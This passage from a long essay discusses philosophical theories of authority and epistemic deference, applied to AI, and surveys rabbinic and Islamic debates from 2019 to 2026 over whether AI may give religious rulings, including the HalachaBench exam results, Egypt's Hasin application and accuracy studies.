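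On Raz's theory, the doctor's knowledge gives him practical authority over Ann, even though nobody appointed him and she never promised to obey him. So someone who is an authority on a subject can sometimes also be in authority over another person.

### The reliable adviser

The philosopher Stephen Darwall thought Raz's test gave authority to too many people. His example is a financial adviser whose client will probably do better by following the adviser's instructions than by choosing her own investments. The adviser passes the test, but a client who ignores him may be foolish without wronging him, and he has no standing to demand that she comply.

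Raz replied that a person can have a duty to follow directives without owing that duty to whoever gives them. He could also say that the adviser only makes conditional recommendations, since the client is free to care about things other than money. And he accepted an independence condition, under which deciding for oneself is sometimes more important than deciding well. A team of government psychologists might choose better friends for a man than he would, but he should still choose his own.

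The reply about conditional advice works for investments but not for religious law, because believers do not usually regard keeping God's law as optional. If a scholar reliably reads the law better than they do, Raz's theory seems to give him authority over them unless the independence condition applies. The Maharal, who preferred honest error to copying, would presumably have said that it does apply, while the Usuli jurists would presumably have said that it does not apply for most believers.

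Raz's theory also limits authority to the people and subjects for which it does some good. A heart surgeon in the next seat would not have to follow the doctor's instructions if she knew more than he did. Raz therefore doubted that any state has all the authority it claims over everyone in its territory. He thought much of the authority states do have comes from their ability to coordinate people. A driver who knows more about road safety than the government still does better to drive on the same side as everyone else.

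Thomas Christiano gives a harder case for Raz. George, who hates the Nazis, agrees to run a chemical weapons factory for them because he is bad at the job and will slow production. Following their orders is the best way for him to act on his reasons for opposing them, so on Raz's account they appear to have authority over him, which is absurd. Nathan Adams proposes that an authority must also be trustworthy and must recognise the responsibility that comes with changing what other people have to do. This requirement would exclude the Nazis and resembles the Muslim jurists' demand that a mufti be upright as well as learned.

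### Finding the expert

Viehoff points out that "the experts should rule" can mean that people must obey someone because she is an expert, as Ann obeys the doctor, or that experts should fill offices whose authority comes from somewhere else. Under the second meaning, if the rules call for the most learned candidate but a less learned one is appointed by mistake, that person still has the powers of the office. Hale took this second view of judges.

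Viehoff thinks the argument for obeying experts usually fails in politics, even though experts exist. Obeying an expert is supposed to make up for a person's own unreliability, so it helps only if that person is better at identifying the expert than at answering the original question. A child can manage this without understanding why, because it obeys its parents because they are its parents. Someone who cannot make shoes can still judge a shoemaker by whether the shoes fit. But people can check a moral expert's past judgements only against their own moral views, which the expert was supposed to improve on.

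A government also needs most people to obey the same expert, and people with different moral views will choose different experts. Even the Twelver Shia, who share a faith, have had difficulty agreeing on who is the most learned jurist.

Laypeople can judge a legal interpretation less easily than a shoemaker's work, but more easily than an expert's moral judgment. They can check whether a scholar quotes a passage correctly, but often cannot tell whether the scholar has applied it correctly unless they know as much law as the scholar does.

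### Authority over belief

Raz was mainly concerned with what people should do. The American philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended his approach to belief in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012). McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, takes the book's central idea to be that authority over belief parallels authority over action. Zagzebski (2014) explains in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* that she wanted to show that even people who value autonomy can rationally believe things on authority, including that of the Catholic Church. Al-Ghazali had defended laypeople who follow jurists in a similar way.

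Jäger, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), criticises Zagzebski's version of pre-emption. On this view, someone who realises that an epistemic authority believes something should believe it too, and should replace all her earlier reasons for or against it with the fact that the authority believes it. The main argument for this is that the authority has a better track record. If a weather forecaster is right more often than Tom, then when Tom overrules her because the sky looks clear, he will usually be exchanging a better judgement for a worse one.

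On the rival view, an expert's opinion is evidence, often very strong, which people should weigh with everything else they know. This view better handles the case of a student who has worked through a proof of a theorem and then hears that her professor accepts it. Under Zagzebski's rule, she should now believe the theorem because the professor does, and no longer because of the proof, which looks like a step backwards.

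However, pre-emption describes some ordinary situations well. Ward (2017), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, notes that a court relying on an expert witness adopts the expert's inferences without independently examining the underlying evidence, so the expert's authority has a structure much like the one Raz described. This helps explain why Scheindlin refused the ethics professors' sworn statements, which could have replaced her own reasoning about the statute.

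### Lange on deferring to AI

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies this debate to machines. Lange starts from Jäger's account of epistemic authority, which requires more than greater reliability. The authority must also be able and prepared to help the other person reach the knowledge she wants, and she must correctly recognise this. Lange thinks that some AI systems already qualify, and calls them artificial epistemic authorities. They give useful information, make fewer errors than human experts in narrow fields, and find patterns in data that no person could. Laypeople cannot follow how these systems reach an answer, but they cannot follow how a specialist does either.

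Some philosophers hold that only something with beliefs can be an authority. Lange argues that such theories are probably wrong, because AI systems plainly seem to work as authorities. This will not persuade anyone who doubts that AI systems are authorities, but people deciding whether to trust software's reading of a scan may not care whether the software believes anything.

He then considers *AI pre-emptionism*, the view that a reliable system's output should replace the user's own reasons. The track-record argument seems even stronger for AI, since software does not get tired and can improve faster than a person. Lange adds that AI systems are free from social and economic pressure, but this is doubtful because the companies that build them are under both.

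Lange thinks the usual objections to pre-emption are also stronger for AI. Authorities can overlook something a layperson knows, and users impressed by an AI system's record may assume it has already considered everything they know. People can also get stuck with bad authorities. They can notice when a human expert contradicts herself or hesitates, but Lange says AI systems show no such signs of failure and may also control what information people see. Finally, a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an AI system's unexplained diagnosis no longer has reasons for her conclusion.

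These last two objections apply better to a program that labels X-rays than to a language model, which can express doubt and will give reasons if asked. But a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer, so a user who reads them may think she understands more than she does.

Lange's alternative is a *total evidence view*, on which an AI's output adds to the user's reasons and does not replace them. A user should withhold or reconsider her deference in four situations:

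- The question lies outside the field in which people have tested the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- A human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees.
- The user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, she defers. A rabbi who knows something about a family that nobody entered into the AI would be in the last of these situations.

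Lange claims three advantages for his view. It helps experts keep their skills, because they have to watch for these exceptions. It justifies human oversight on grounds of accuracy as well as morality. It also implies that people who distrust an untested system are reasonable, not merely afraid of technology. He thinks few current systems meet his conditions, though some medical imaging systems come close.

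The exceptions are sensible, but they make his view less of an alternative than it first appears. When none applies, the user defers and need not weigh the output against anything. In practice this is close to Raz's rule of following an authority while watching for clear mistakes. Looking for exceptions also may not preserve experts' skills, since a doctor who finds only one a year may get out of practice.

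### Counting judges and copies

A majority of judges can be more accurate than any one of them. Suppose nine judges answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning that one judge's mistake does not make another's more likely. The majority is right when at least five judges are. There are 126 ways to choose five judges from nine, so the chance that exactly five are right is 126 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3⁴, or about 17 per cent. Adding the chances for six, seven, eight and nine gives a total of about 90 per cent. The French mathematician Condorcet published calculations of this kind in 1785.

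The vote is therefore more accurate than a single master who is right 85 per cent of the time, but less accurate than one who is right 95 per cent. This is a better defence of majority rule than the one the rabbis drew from Exodus, but it would not have helped them against Eliezer, because the heavenly voice had implied that he was always right.

The result also depends on the judges' independence. Suppose that on half of all questions the nine judges all copy their answer from the same book, which is right 70 per cent of the time, and on the other half they answer independently. Their majority is then right only about 80 per cent of the time, less often than the master, who is right 85 per cent of the time.

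Nine copies of one language model are like judges who always use the same book. If training left the model with a false belief about a statute, all nine will probably repeat it. Answers can vary between runs because the software usually picks words partly at random. A vote can remove some of this variation, but it moves the result towards the answer the model favours, whether or not that answer is right. If the model answers a particular question correctly in 40 per cent of runs, the majority of nine runs will be right only about 27 per cent of the time. Models from different companies may be more independent, though they have often learned from much of the same text.

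Suppose that an AI is right 90 per cent of the time and a person 70 per cent of the time, again with independent errors on yes-or-no questions. Out of 100 questions, they will on average both be right on 63 and both be wrong on 3. They will disagree on the other 34, and the AI will be right on 27 of these, or about 79 per cent.

If the person knows nothing else about the question, he should go with the AI whether he accepts pre-emption or weighs the evidence. The two views differ only in how confident he should be. If he weighs the evidence, he can be about 95 per cent confident when the AI agrees with him and 79 per cent confident when it does not, whereas if he discards his own opinion, he can be only 90 per cent confident every time. To do better than the AI, he would have to recognise some of the 7 questions that only he gets right, without also overruling the AI on too many of the 27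 that only it gets right.

If only accuracy matters, then, the decision should often go to whoever is right more often. Leaving it with the person who is right 70 per cent of the time needs another reason, such as his being answerable for the result or the value of people deciding for themselves. The meaning of the 90 per cent figure also depends on how the answers were checked. A later biopsy can show whether an AI read a scan correctly. With a disputed law, the usual check is what judges or rabbis decided, so a high score may show only that the AI agrees with the people it would replace.

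## Rabbis and AI, 2019 to 2026

In June 2019 the law committee of the Conservative movement, a mainly American denomination between Orthodox and Reform Judaism, voted eighteen to none to approve a responsum on artificial intelligence. In the responsum, *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, Nevins (2019) asked whether Jews are liable for work that machines do for them on the Sabbath, whether machines may make life-and-death decisions, and whether a robot could perform a commandment or count as a person. He was writing three years before ChatGPT and did not ask whether a machine could be a posek. But he had to decide what a thinking machine lacks, and later rabbis gave similar answers when they discussed chatbots.

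His precedents included the golem, an artificial man. In the Talmud, Rava makes a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him, gets no reply and returns him to dust. Zvi Hirsch Ashkenazi, who died in 1718, decided that such a creature could not be one of the ten people needed for communal prayer, reasoning that Zeira would not have destroyed one that could serve that purpose. Ashkenazi's son, Jacob Emden, compared the golem to an animal in human form, partly because it could not speak.

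By 2019 digital assistants could hold a simple conversation, so Nevins could not rely on the golem's silence. He argued instead that a machine cannot appreciate what an action means, accept or reject responsibility, feel fear or love, or serve God. A robot may therefore bring a prayer book to someone who cannot fetch it, but cannot pray for him. Nevins also required humans to authorise any decision to kill, but allowed vehicles to act alone when waiting for a human would cause deaths.

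He treated responsibility partly as a legal matter. In Talmudic law, someone who commits a sin on another person's behalf normally takes the blame, unless he wasn't free to refuse. A machine can't refuse a task or pay a fine, so at least some of the blame falls on its user. By the same reasoning, a rabbi who copied a ruling from a machine would be responsible for it himself.

### Quoting a ruling and making one

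In June 2023 Gil Student, an American Orthodox rabbi, asked whether an AI could be a posek. Jewish Vues printed his essay in full as *Is an AI Posek Kosher?*, and Mosaic excerpted it as *Can Artificial Intelligence Render Decisions of Jewish Law?* Student dismissed the chatbots of the day as often laughably wrong, but he imagined a better system that had mastered all of rabbinic literature, forgot nothing and reasoned like a rabbi.

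Student doubted the common argument that a posek needs God's help and a machine would not get it. The argument would hold if God helps the rabbi for the rabbi's own sake, since a machine has done nothing to deserve help. But if God helps for the sake of the person asking, he could presumably do so through a machine. Student also considered arguing that if a learned gentile may not rule, a machine certainly may not. But he knew of no text that disqualified the gentile, so he needed a reason that would disqualify both.

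He found one in the Shulchan Arukh's limits on students whose teachers are alive. The opinion that lets such a student quote an existing ruling goes back to Meir of Rothenburg, a thirteenth-century German rabbi, who did not count quoting as ruling. Student concluded that quoting an existing ruling only gives people information, whereas making a new one changes their religious situation. The Talmud also says that once a rabbi has forbidden something in a particular case, another rabbi may not permit it. One explanation is that the first rabbi's ruling makes the thing itself, such as a particular chicken, forbidden, rather than only stating the law about it.

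Isaac of Corbeil, a thirteenth-century French rabbi, counted giving rulings as a commandment for anyone capable of it. Student inferred that only people whom the commandments bind can create a halakhic reality for others. A qualified Jewish man, woman or even child could therefore be a posek, but a gentile or an AI could not. An AI could still direct people to existing rulings, perhaps better than a person could, and collect sources for a rabbi.

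No improvement in the software can refute this argument, but it shows less than Student wanted. If giving a ruling is a commandment, a machine that gives one does not fulfill the commandment, just as a machine that drops coins into a poor man's hand does not fulfill the commandment of charity. But the poor man can still spend the coins, and a person might likewise be able to rely on the machine's ruling. To rule that out, Student must also show that a ruling works only if the right kind of person gives it. His evidence is one explanation of the rule about the second rabbi, but that rule might simply protect the first rabbi's dignity.

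It is also hard to say where quoting a ruling ends and judgment begins. Even the man ibn Migash described, who relied on the Geonic responsa, had to decide which ruling fitted each case.

### What rabbis thought a machine lacked

That same month, four Orthodox rabbis, Dovid Cohen, Hershel Schachter, Zalman Graus and Yoni Levin, discussed AI rulings on a podcast. Brand used ChatGPT to help summarise the episode in *Can Artificial Intelligence Pasken?* (*pasken* is Yiddish for giving a halakhic ruling). The summary combines the rabbis' arguments without attributing them to individuals. The arguments are quite different, and better software would address only some of them.

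The rabbis appealed to divine assistance, which Student had doubted that same month. Their appeal is compatible with the position of Rabbi Joshua, who refused a heavenly voice that would have replaced the rabbis' reasoning, since a rabbi who prays before ruling wants help with his own reasoning. But nobody can tell when that help has come. Two devout rabbis often reach opposite conclusions, and the person who asked has to choose between them in some other way.

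They also said that a machine does not belong to the chain of people who receive and pass on the tradition. Local custom sometimes overrides the written law, and a rabbi learns much of this from his teachers. Critics in the Talmud made the same complaint about the man who had learned the Mishnah but had not served scholars. Part of what he missed was information, which somebody could write down and give to a machine. But if a rabbi must himself belong to the chain, giving a machine more text will not qualify it.

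In *AI Paskening Halacha*, Raskin, a rabbi in the Israeli city of Petah Tikva, says that a posek must know the sources, the details of the question and how the law applies to the person asking. The answer may depend on whether she is asking before or after the event, whether she is in serious difficulty and how observant she is. A chatbot can ask about all of these but must rely on her answers, whereas a rabbi who has known her family for twenty years may realise that she has left out the most important fact.

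The rabbis' remaining arguments were about eligibility and trust. Halakha reserves some roles, such as judge, witness and scribe of sacred texts, for Jews. The rabbis added that a machine cannot hold a position of trust because it can neither lie nor tell the truth. This is close to Nevins's point about responsibility. People trust a witness partly because he could have lied and chose not to, and partly because they can blame him if he did lie. But people also rely on instruments that can't lie, such as thermometers, when they have checked that they work.

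### Abraham's case for the machine

Michael Abraham, the Israeli rabbi who largely agrees with the Maharal about independent judgement, thinks most of these objections come from fear. His September 2023 column, *On Technological Phobias and AI Rulings*, begins with self-driving cars. Nevins had acknowledged that human error causes about nine in ten American road deaths, but still wanted humans to supervise. Abraham thinks that preferring human drivers when they kill more people is a phobia, even if people give ethical reasons for it.

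He treats rulings similarly. Jews had to obey the Sanhedrin because it had formal authority. He thinks modern poskim have no such authority, and that people rely on them only because experts are usually right. If a machine became as expert, people could rely on it for the same reason. He proposed giving a machine cases to decide, having poskim assess its rulings, and testing it on the Israeli rabbinate's ordination exams.

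Abraham was answering two Israeli rabbis. Yaakov Ariel had said that only human thought can decide halakha. He cited another rabbi, Menashe Klein, who preferred a Torah scroll checked by a person who had made a mistake to one checked correctly by a computer. Abraham called this absurd, since checking letters is an ideal job for a computer. One of his readers offered a better defence of Ariel, arguing that people may breathe even though the air contains tiny organisms they may not eat, because the law is for humans, not angels. On this view, a ruling is correct partly because it seems reasonable to people. Abraham replied that software might learn to judge what seems reasonable too.

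Yuval Cherlow had asked about a machine that made no errors. He still objected that halakha limits who may be a judge, that a posek should adapt a ruling to the person, and that people often ask a question because they want a relationship with the rabbi. His example was Moshe Feinstein, a leading American posek of the twentieth century, who let a guide dog into a synagogue. Cherlow believed Feinstein first saw, for human reasons, that he had to permit it, and only then looked for legal arguments.

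Abraham answered that limits on who may judge apply only to formal authority. A town's rabbi has such authority, but it comes from the community's consent, and the community could give it to a cowherd. Abraham thinks people who want a relationship with a rabbi should see one, but that this is no reason to forbid others to ask a machine. As for adapting the ruling, he thinks a posek should set out the permissible options and the drawbacks of each, then let the person choose.

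A reader asked Abraham whether he would also accept a gentile's ruling. Abraham replied that there is no such thing as a valid ruling, only people who know the law and people who do not. He said that people should learn from a gentile who knows the law and can be trusted to tell the truth.

This is the clearest argument for treating a posek purely as an expert, and it fits the way many Jews choose one. But Abraham also says that most practical questions have no single correct conclusion, and that only the arguments can be right or wrong. A woman could then learn from an accurate machine which options were defensible, but not which to take. She may have asked because she didn't feel able to decide. Abraham would send her to anyone she finds helpful. That is reasonable advice, but his test of expertise leaves out an important part of a rabbi's work.

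### "Not in heaven" again

In an online exchange in March 2025, the reader who cited the Maharal against AI rulings also cited "It is not in heaven". He argued that God gave the law to human beings, so human understanding should prevail even if a machine comes closer to the truth. He applied this only to new questions and did not object to a machine that pointed people to existing rulings.

Abraham replied that the machine imitates human judgement and so gives the ruling a human would give. This reply works only while the machine's rulings match those of good human judges. If a ruling differed from theirs and was right, the machine would be in the same position as the voice that supported Eliezer, and the reader's objection would apply in full.

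Abraham could have answered that a machine can give reasons, which the voice did not. A rabbi who reads the machine's argument, checks the sources and changes his mind is still ruling on his own understanding, as he would be if a student had persuaded him. The principle is a stronger objection when a rabbi adopts an answer he cannot follow.

Another participant, Shlomo, asked why he should set aside his own view for a machine's. Abraham asked who had told him to. Shlomo also asked whether a rabbinical court would count the machine's opinion as a vote, and assumed that it would not. Abraham did not answer this question, which is a good test of his position. A judge can be persuaded by a book without giving the book a vote. In the 2023 column, Abraham had conceded that a Sanhedrin of machines with power to bind people might need a separate discussion.

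### HalachaBench

In November 2026 a project called HalachaBench ran part of the test that Abraham had proposed. Berger (2026) describes the method in *הבינה המלאכותית נבחנה במבחני הרבנות*, a report for the Israeli news site Kipa. The project used 60 questions from five of that autumn's ordination exam papers from the Chief Rabbinate, Israel's official rabbinic authority. The questions covered menstrual purity, marriage, the commandments that depend on the Land of Israel, ritual baths, and prayer and blessings. The models worked without books or internet access and answered every question three times to test their consistency.

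Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 79.7 out of 100, missing about a fifth of what the marking guides required. GPT-6 Astra followed with 73.3 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 72.8. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 69.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 64.4. Most models that anyone can download did much worse.

The Rabbinate does not publish official answers, so the project had Claude Fable 5.1 write the marking guides, listing the medieval opinions, sources and final ruling that each answer needed. Other models reviewed the guides, and the project checked about 2,000 of the sources against Sefaria, the online library of Jewish texts. GPT-6 Astra then marked the answers. No rabbi checked the guides or the marking. Both models were also tested themselves, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first and GPT-6 Astra second.

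The check against Sefaria should have caught most invented sources, but it would not have caught wrong conclusions drawn from real ones. If Claude Fable 5.1 was wrong about which opinion the law follows, it could have put the error in the guide and then gained marks for repeating it. The project calls the results preliminary and an intellectual exercise, not a basis for rulings.

Two engineers behind the project discussed it on another podcast, which NEWSru.co.il's *Авторы проекта HalachaBench рассказали о том, как ИИ проходил экзамен на раввина* (2026) summarises in Russian. They said the questions appeared after the models were trained, so the models could not have memorised the answers, and they had cross-checked the marks with different systems to reduce bias. They considered almost 80 an excellent score even for a person. xAI's Grok scored only about 22 or 23. An older OpenAI model beat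 a newer one because it wrote fuller answers. The engineers suspected that OpenAI had trained the newer one to be brief, so the scores partly measure how much a model writes.

The models did best on prayer and tithes, where the rules are more formal, and worst on marital intimacy and menstrual purity. On the last two subjects, people often need an answer about their own circumstances, and a rabbi may have to look at the colour of a stain. An exam question already describes such facts, so even a perfect score would not show that a model could handle the actual case.

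Rabbi Avraham Stav called the results fascinating, but asked how the models would do with books and the internet. He pointed out that the models, unlike a human rabbi, don't have to answer him on the Sabbath, when Jews may not use computers. He is right that a closed-book exam is a strange way to test software that can search a library. Such an exam mainly tests Rav Yosef's kind of knowledge. In 2023, one of Abraham's readers had suggested that the internet had already made a "Sinai" less valuable, and that AI would now do the same to the uprooter of mountains. Abraham replied that a person's study keeps its value even if a machine does it better, just as a genius does not make other people's study pointless.

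HalachaBench is good evidence that the best models know a lot of halakha. Abraham's test would still require poskim to mark the answers.

### Harel's four tasks

Aharon Harel, who heads the Moriah yeshiva in Israel, uses AI almost every day but does not trust it. *ChatGPT and the Shulchan Aruch* (Amar, 2026) reports his lesson on the subject, published in early December 2026. Harel said that almost every time he asks a complex question, the answer includes some invented information, such as responsa that do not exist, with convincing titles and references. He keeps using it "because it gets half the things right". *Может ли нейросеть заменить раввина?* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026) reports that he spends fifteen hours a day answering halakhic questions. He thinks models produce more invented information in this field because there are far fewer questions to train them on than in a field like medicine.

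This is compatible with the HalachaBench results, although it sounds much worse. Exam questions have answers in the standard books, while people bring a posek like Harel the questions that their own rabbis could not answer. A mostly correct exam answer with one invented responsum might also earn a decent mark, even though a rabbi who relied on that responsum could give a wrong ruling.

Harel divided a posek's work into four tasks:

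- **Informing**, which means finding sources and explaining existing law. AI can help if the rabbi checks the sources in the books themselves.
- **Choosing between opinions** when authorities disagree. Harel would not give this to AI at all.
- **Applying** the law to a complicated case. AI may suggest where to start, but may not rule.
- **Ruling on new questions**, which Kener (2026), in *ИИ знает Галаху*, describes as halakha as a creative process. Here too Harel accepts suggestions but not decisions.

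Harel's own best example of AI's usefulness came from a new question he was asked, about something the Shulchan Arukh does not explicitly discuss. The AI suggested a direction, and Harel then read the earlier and later authorities and consulted another rabbi. The AI thus helped with a task that he says it may not perform, and the help was safe because he could check it. Someone without his training could have received the same suggestion and been unable to tell whether it was right.

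Harel began the lesson with two articles from *Techumin*, an Israeli journal of halakha. One author rejects the idea of an AI posek and the other considers what future systems might do, but according to Harel, both agree that nobody should rely on AI for rulings yet. *Techumin* had already published an article on liability for self-driving cars by the time Nevins wrote. Hecht (2026), in *תחומין כרך מ"ו*, reports that the journal's July 2026 volume includes a debate about AI in rabbinical courts.

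Unlike Abraham, Harel does not think accuracy would be enough, because a posek also needs a tradition from his teachers, an understanding of real life, humility and reverence for heaven. "Even when AI no longer lies, it will not have reverence for Heaven," he said. He admitted that he is afraid of misleading people who bring him questions. He does not regard a chatbot's apology for a mistake as humility.

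This fear makes a rabbi look things up again, ask a colleague or admit he does not know. Software could do these things without being afraid. But Harel also thinks the fear is part of the ruling itself, because the rabbi has taken on the burden of possibly leading another person into sin. He asked what would be left of a posek who only passed on a machine's answers, and warned that the world of halakha "could be completely destroyed".

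### Women and the Rabbinate's exams

HalachaBench used exams that the Rabbinate had recently opened to women. Seth Farber, who leads the Israeli advocacy group ITIM, had tried to negotiate access for them. In OPB's *Orthodox Jewish women in Israel may now take a rabbinic exam* (2026), he recalls a senior official at the religious affairs ministry telling him, about six years earlier, "Over my dead body will women ever study texts like this."

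ITIM then petitioned the Supreme Court, sitting as the High Court of Justice, on behalf of eight women halakhic scholars. According to JNS, they argued that excluding women from these exams was discriminatory because the state can require the exams for some civil service jobs. After the petition, women took a separate government exam of equivalent standard, which could show what they knew but was not the Rabbinate's own exam.

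In July 2025 the court ruled that women must be allowed to take the Rabbinate's exams. The chief rabbis asked for a retrial, and according to Religion Watch's *Israeli court ruling adds momentum to women's rabbinical activity in Orthodox Judaism*, the court refused in November. On 27 April 2026, after hours of delay and an emergency injunction, three women sat one of the exams. In June one woman became the first to pass an exam, on the laws of mourning. Israel National News' *After Supreme Court ruling* (2026) says she must pass five more to be eligible for ordination. But the Rabbinate does not ordain women or recognise them as rabbis, and RNS's *Despite obstructions, Israeli women sit for rabbinate exams in a historic first* (2026) says passing the exams will not give them the title.

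The Rabbinate can argue that the exams exist to choose rabbis, so anyone who cannot become one has no reason to take them. It can also argue that knowledge alone has never been enough for office. In antiquity, learned men were refused ordination for reasons unrelated to learning, and Cherlow notes that halakha has formal rules about who may judge, which exclude women as well as gentiles. On this view, a religious community may decide who holds its offices, and a state court should not decide for it.

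The women can accept that having the knowledge is separate from holding the office, and their case partly depended on this. Passing the exams does not make anyone a rabbi, so the court could open them to women without ordering the Rabbinate to ordain anybody. The Rabbinate had tied knowledge to office by letting only people eligible to be rabbis take the exams. The state then used the same exams to fill jobs outside the rabbinate, so women lost job opportunities as well as a religious title.

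The reasons rabbis give for refusing AI the role of posek do not apply to these women. They have teachers, can know the people who ask them questions, and can fear God and answer for their mistakes. The commandments bind them, which is why Student says a qualified woman can be a posek, although he treats being a rabbi as a separate matter. Abraham's reply to Cherlow also supports their case, since he thinks formal disqualifications do not matter for rulings that rest on expertise. If the Rabbinate refuses them the title, it has to rely on a rule about women and cannot claim to be protecting the quality of judgement.

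A requirement beyond knowledge can therefore improve rulings or merely exclude people. Requiring a candidate to have worked under an experienced rabbi, or to take responsibility for rulings, may make the rulings better, and a woman can meet both conditions. A rule that no woman may hold the title excludes women regardless of their ability. Its defenders may believe that God or tradition requires it, but Harel gave a different defence when he said he was afraid of misleading people.

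## Muftis and AI, 2023 to 2026

On 22 September 2025 Nazir Ayyad, Egypt's Grand Mufti and the head of its state fatwa body, Dar al-Ifta, ruled that Muslims may not rely on AI applications to obtain a fatwa. He was answering a person who often asked such applications about Islamic law. Dar al-Ifta's English version of his answer, *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*, gives his reasons at length.

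Ayyad accepted that AI is lawful in principle. He cited a Quranic verse that God has made everything in the heavens and on earth serve people, and a hadith that whatever God has left unmentioned is pardoned. He also used the thirteenth-century jurist al-Izz ibn Abd al-Salam's maxim that a means has the same legal status as its purpose. Asking for a fatwa is a lawful purpose, so the maxim alone would seem to permit the questioner's habit. Ayyad therefore had to show that an application's answers are not fatwas.

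Ayyad began with al-Nawawi's description of the mufti as an heir of the prophets who performs a duty on the community's behalf, risks making mistakes and in effect signs for God. He then took a list of conditions from Ibn al-Salah. A mufti must be a Muslim, legally accountable for his actions, honest, trustworthy, upright, of sound mind, alert and able to derive rulings. People may not rely on someone who lacks these qualities, even if he is a mujtahid.

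This list alone would permanently exclude any software, since a program is neither a Muslim nor legally accountable. But most of Ayyad's objections to AI concern its quality. He said that experience had shown its answers to be sometimes right, sometimes wrong and sometimes contrary to established rulings, that it follows no sound method, and that it cannot assess the information it starts from. He also quoted al-Qarafi, who thought it ignorant to keep applying a ruling based on custom after the custom has changed. Ayyad concluded that no current application matches a qualified mufti's knowledge and flexibility. The Arabic original, *حكم استخدام تطبيقات الذكاء الاصطناعي (AI) في الاستفتاء*, includes the words for "until now" in this sentence.

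Ayyad would not need to add "until now" if he thought software ineligible in principle. He may have wanted to give every argument he had, but his conclusion as written depends on facts about software that could change. Al-Qarafi's warning is also a weaker objection to AI than it seems. It is fair against a program that has learned mostly from old books, but it applies equally to a mufti who has done the same, and a program can ask where the user lives.

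Ayyad relied more on principle in *Resolving Family Issues*, an article for Dar al-Ifta that distinguished finding information from seeking authoritative guidance. He approved of using AI to find sources, compare scholars' opinions, translate, and prepare a question before taking it to a scholar. He did not want it to issue fatwas, because it does not bear a mufti's responsibility and may not understand the person asking. His main example was marriage. A question about divorce may follow years of quarrelling, and the couple may need mediation more than a ruling. The Quran prescribes an arbiter from each family in such cases. A chatbot that tells a husband his divorce has taken effect could end a marriage that the arbiters might have saved.

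This is a good reason to send the couple to someone who can talk to both of them, but a weaker reason to prefer a distant mufti to a chatbot. The question Ayyad answered in 2025 was two sentences long, and he probably knew nothing else about the person who sent it.

### Egypt's own application

By July 2026 Ayyad was planning an AI system of his own. He announced the project at a book fair in Alexandria. The Egyptian newspaper Youm7 reported that it would use more than 200,000 written fatwas and 3 million archived answers. Youm7 also reported him saying that muftis could not settle modern questions such as organ donation and cosmetic surgery without help from specialists. Dar al-Ifta named the system Hasin, Arabic for "fortified". By late October, the newspaper Shorouk was reporting a collection of 10 million fatwas and 30 million legal and linguistic entries.

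Youm7 reported on 23 October that the launch was about two days away, but on 26 November Hisham Rabie wrote in a column for the news site Vetogate that Dar al-Ifta was still preparing for it and that the application would answer the public's questions about fatwas. Ayyad said that Hasin differs from general AI applications because it works within a closed and secure body of knowledge. Youm7's headline presented this as protection from hallucination, the tendency of language models to invent information. On 25 November the news site Akhbar EG reported Ayyad as saying that Hasin was an aid and could not replace scholars and muftis.

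Ayyad told people not to get fatwas from AI, but a year later he was promoting Hasin, an AI application that answers questions about fatwas. The two positions are compatible if Hasin only passes on what human muftis have already ruled. Ibn Rushd similarly let people who had memorised Maliki opinions relay them where there was no mufti to ask.

However, software acting as a messenger still has to choose among 10 million fatwas. Al-Qarafi let a beginner answer only when his book dealt with the exact case, and the software must determine whether an archived case is the same as the user's. The muftis who wrote those fatwas were also answering particular people at particular times, so some may be out of date for the reason Ayyad quoted from al-Qarafi. A closed collection makes invented sources less likely, but it solves neither problem.

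Other Egyptian officials kept to the 2025 ruling. In July, Mustafa Abdel Karim, who sits on the Grand Mufti's senior advisory committee, said on television that people would not let an amateur treat their bodies and should not let one treat their religion. According to Vetogate, he said AI was useful for research but warned that it attributes statements to scholars who never made them. On 1 December, the head of Egypt's Supreme Council for Islamic Affairs said that AI tools were neither an approved religious reference nor a standard for legal rulings, as Shorouk reported.

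### Other countries

Muslim institutions elsewhere have mostly made the same distinction between helping a mufti and being one. AIBIG's *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas*, from a unit of a Malaysian university, holds that AI may support research for fatwas but must never take over the mufti's role. Jordan's state fatwa department published *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Issuing Fatwas* (al-Sharif, 2026), an article by one of its researchers on how far muftis can use AI without compromising the foundations of Islamic law. Neither text is a formal ruling like Ayyad's. According to Youm7, Ayyad presented Hasin to a delegation from Indonesia's council of Islamic scholars in Cairo in November 2026.

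The Gulf states automated some of this work earlier. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (Ahmad, 2026) describes Virtual Ifta, a system that Dubai's religious affairs department launched to answer a fixed set of common questions by chat. In the Grand Mosque in Mecca, Saudi authorities installed robots that guide pilgrims in several languages and can connect them to a human scholar by video. Both designs limit what the machine has to decide, because Dubai's officials could check every answer in advance and pilgrims in Mecca can ask a scholar when a question is too hard for the robot.

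Many private chatbots have no such limits. Ahmad lists one, SheikhGPT, which presents itself as a virtual scholar and discloses little about its sources. Another, Ansari Chat, has public code and can give several scholars' views.

### Errors that better models can correct

Researchers have tested the officials' complaints about accuracy. For *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025), Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues wrote 120 questions on topics such as prayer, fasting and marriage, using a Kuwaiti encyclopedia that gives the position of each of the four Sunni schools. For example, the Hanafi and Maliki schools do not prescribe a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere, while the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools do. The researchers asked each question once for each school in both English and Arabic, for a total of 960 questions.

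They tested six models. GPT-4o marked each answer as wrong, partly correct or fully correct, and people checked a tenth of the marks. The table gives the percentage of answers marked fully correct for each of the three best models.

| Model | Maliki (English) | Hanafi (English) | Shafi'i (English) | Hanbali (English) | All English | All Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 56 | 41 | 49 | 46 | 28 |
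| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34 | 50 | 36 | 42 | 41 | 26 |
| Fanar | 35 | 35 | 42 | 35 | 37 | 28 |

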